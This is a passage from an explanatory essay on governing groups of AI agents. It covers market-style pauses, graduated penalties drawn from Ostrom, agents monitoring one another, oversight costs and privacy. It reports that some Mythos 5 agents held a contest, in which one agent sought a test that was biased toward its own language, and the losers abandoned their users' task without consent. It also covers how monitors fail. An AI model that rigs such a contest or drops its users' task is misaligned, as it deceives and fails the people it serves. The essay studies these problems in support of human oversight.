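A pause is often less disruptive than a shutdown. The five-second halt in 2010 gave the futures market time to recover, and stock exchanges have long used such circuit breakers. Reid and colleagues propose a similar system for agents, in which a monitor first slows them down and then pauses the whole market if the problem continues. The thresholds are hard to choose, because if they are too low, harmless bursts of activity will keep stopping the market, and if they are too high, the pause will come too late. A waiting period before large deals take effect would give people time to cancel them. Once the other firm has shipped the goods, only a contract or a court can force it to undo the deal.

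### Can agents police one another?

If people are too slow to watch every agent, other agents might do it for them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied human communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them or relying on a distant authority to watch everyone. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody was allowed to send more cows to the mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine.

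Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features. Members could help change the rules. Monitors were members themselves or answered to them. Penalties were graduated, so a first offence might bring a small fine and repeated offences a much larger one. Members could also settle disputes at little expense, and governments recognised the community's right to make its own rules.

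Graduated penalties would suit agents because an accusation may be false and a breach may be an honest mistake. An agent could be slowed down after a first breach and have its access to the shared database suspended after a second. After a third, a person could decide whether to remove it. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations give this some support, since fewer good agents were removed when repeated false reports brought heavier penalties.

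But agents differ from villagers in ways that weaken the comparison. A villager who cheats still has to live beside the neighbours, while an operator can restart an agent under a new name. As Anthropic puts it, agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Penalties would therefore have to follow the operator, which requires identifiers that link agents to operators. Agents also don't reliably invent good rules by themselves. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

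Agents that object also need someone who will read their objections and has the power to act on them. At Google DeepMind, whistleblowing agents sent complaints to a channel that nobody read until the run was over. A better system would send complaints to a person on duty who could suspend the grader and remove suspect proofs from the library. When Anthropic's agents came into conflict over programming languages, many of those that reached a truce asked for a human to intervene. They were right to, because only the people who had given the conflicting instructions could decide which language they wanted.

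Some Mythos 5 agents ended their fighting by holding a contest to see whose version of the program ran best. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers gave up the task their users had set, although no user had agreed to the contest. Agents can therefore fail their users even when they resolve a conflict among themselves.

Another problem with using agents as monitors is that they may share the group's weaknesses. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend using a mix of different models. This is only a partial remedy, because the AI Village agents came from different companies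 and still pursued the same nonexistent list.

A monitor that has to persuade the group may also fail even when it is right. Anthropic had four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A monitor that notices something the others have missed should therefore be able to alert a person without first persuading the group.

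### Does oversight cost too much?

Oversight could suppress the coordination that makes groups useful. In Anthropic's bug-hunting test, the group was no more efficient than separate agents within the same areas of code, but it found different flaws. The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, about half of them in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. The separate agents used about a quarter as much computation and found 21, 12 of which the group also found. A company that banned communication between agents for safety would miss some of the flaws that only the group found.

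Logging and automatic checks needn't have that effect. The Fermat team worked under both and finished in 28.7 hours, whereas an earlier project with dozens of agents and a researcher had taken 11 days. The newer team also used a different model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so the comparison doesn't show how much oversight slows a group. The newer project does show that a large group can do difficult work while software checks its commands. Human approval takes more time, so companies have good reason to save it for actions that are risky or hard to undo.

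The privacy objection is stronger. An agent that manages someone's email and money leaves a detailed record of that person's life, which a company or government could misuse. Chan and colleagues (2024) note that a monitor can check actions as they happen without storing them. When records are necessary, a company could release only summaries, remove names, or require an investigator to justify each request. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Some conflict remains, because an investigator needs stored records to reconstruct an incident.

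### When nobody is in charge

On the open internet, no one can require every operator to identify its agents, and no one can order a whole group to stop. Reid and colleagues say that the infrastructure to monitor such groups doesn't yet exist. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies that rent out computers could help detect very large groups, which need a lot of computing power. These companies might find a group whose operator wanted to hide it, but they would miss thousands of small operators whose agents cause harm only in combination. This approach would also give the companies more power to watch their customers.

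For now, a firm can protect itself by limiting its agent to a narrow job, such as answering questions about a product, so that a hostile stranger can't make it do much damage. Or it can give the agent more freedom but have it deal mainly with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, while treating all of them as untrusted. Some measures, such as tools that let a user intervene or undo an agent's actions, help even if few others adopt them (Chan et al., 2025), so a firm can use them without waiting for an international agreement.

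These measures limit what a firm's own agent can do and what can be done to it, but they don't give anyone authority over the rest of the group. If one of the two booksellers had switched off its bot in 2011, the price of the textbook would have stopped climbing. But in a market with thousands of bots, a careful seller could withdraw its own and the others would carry on.
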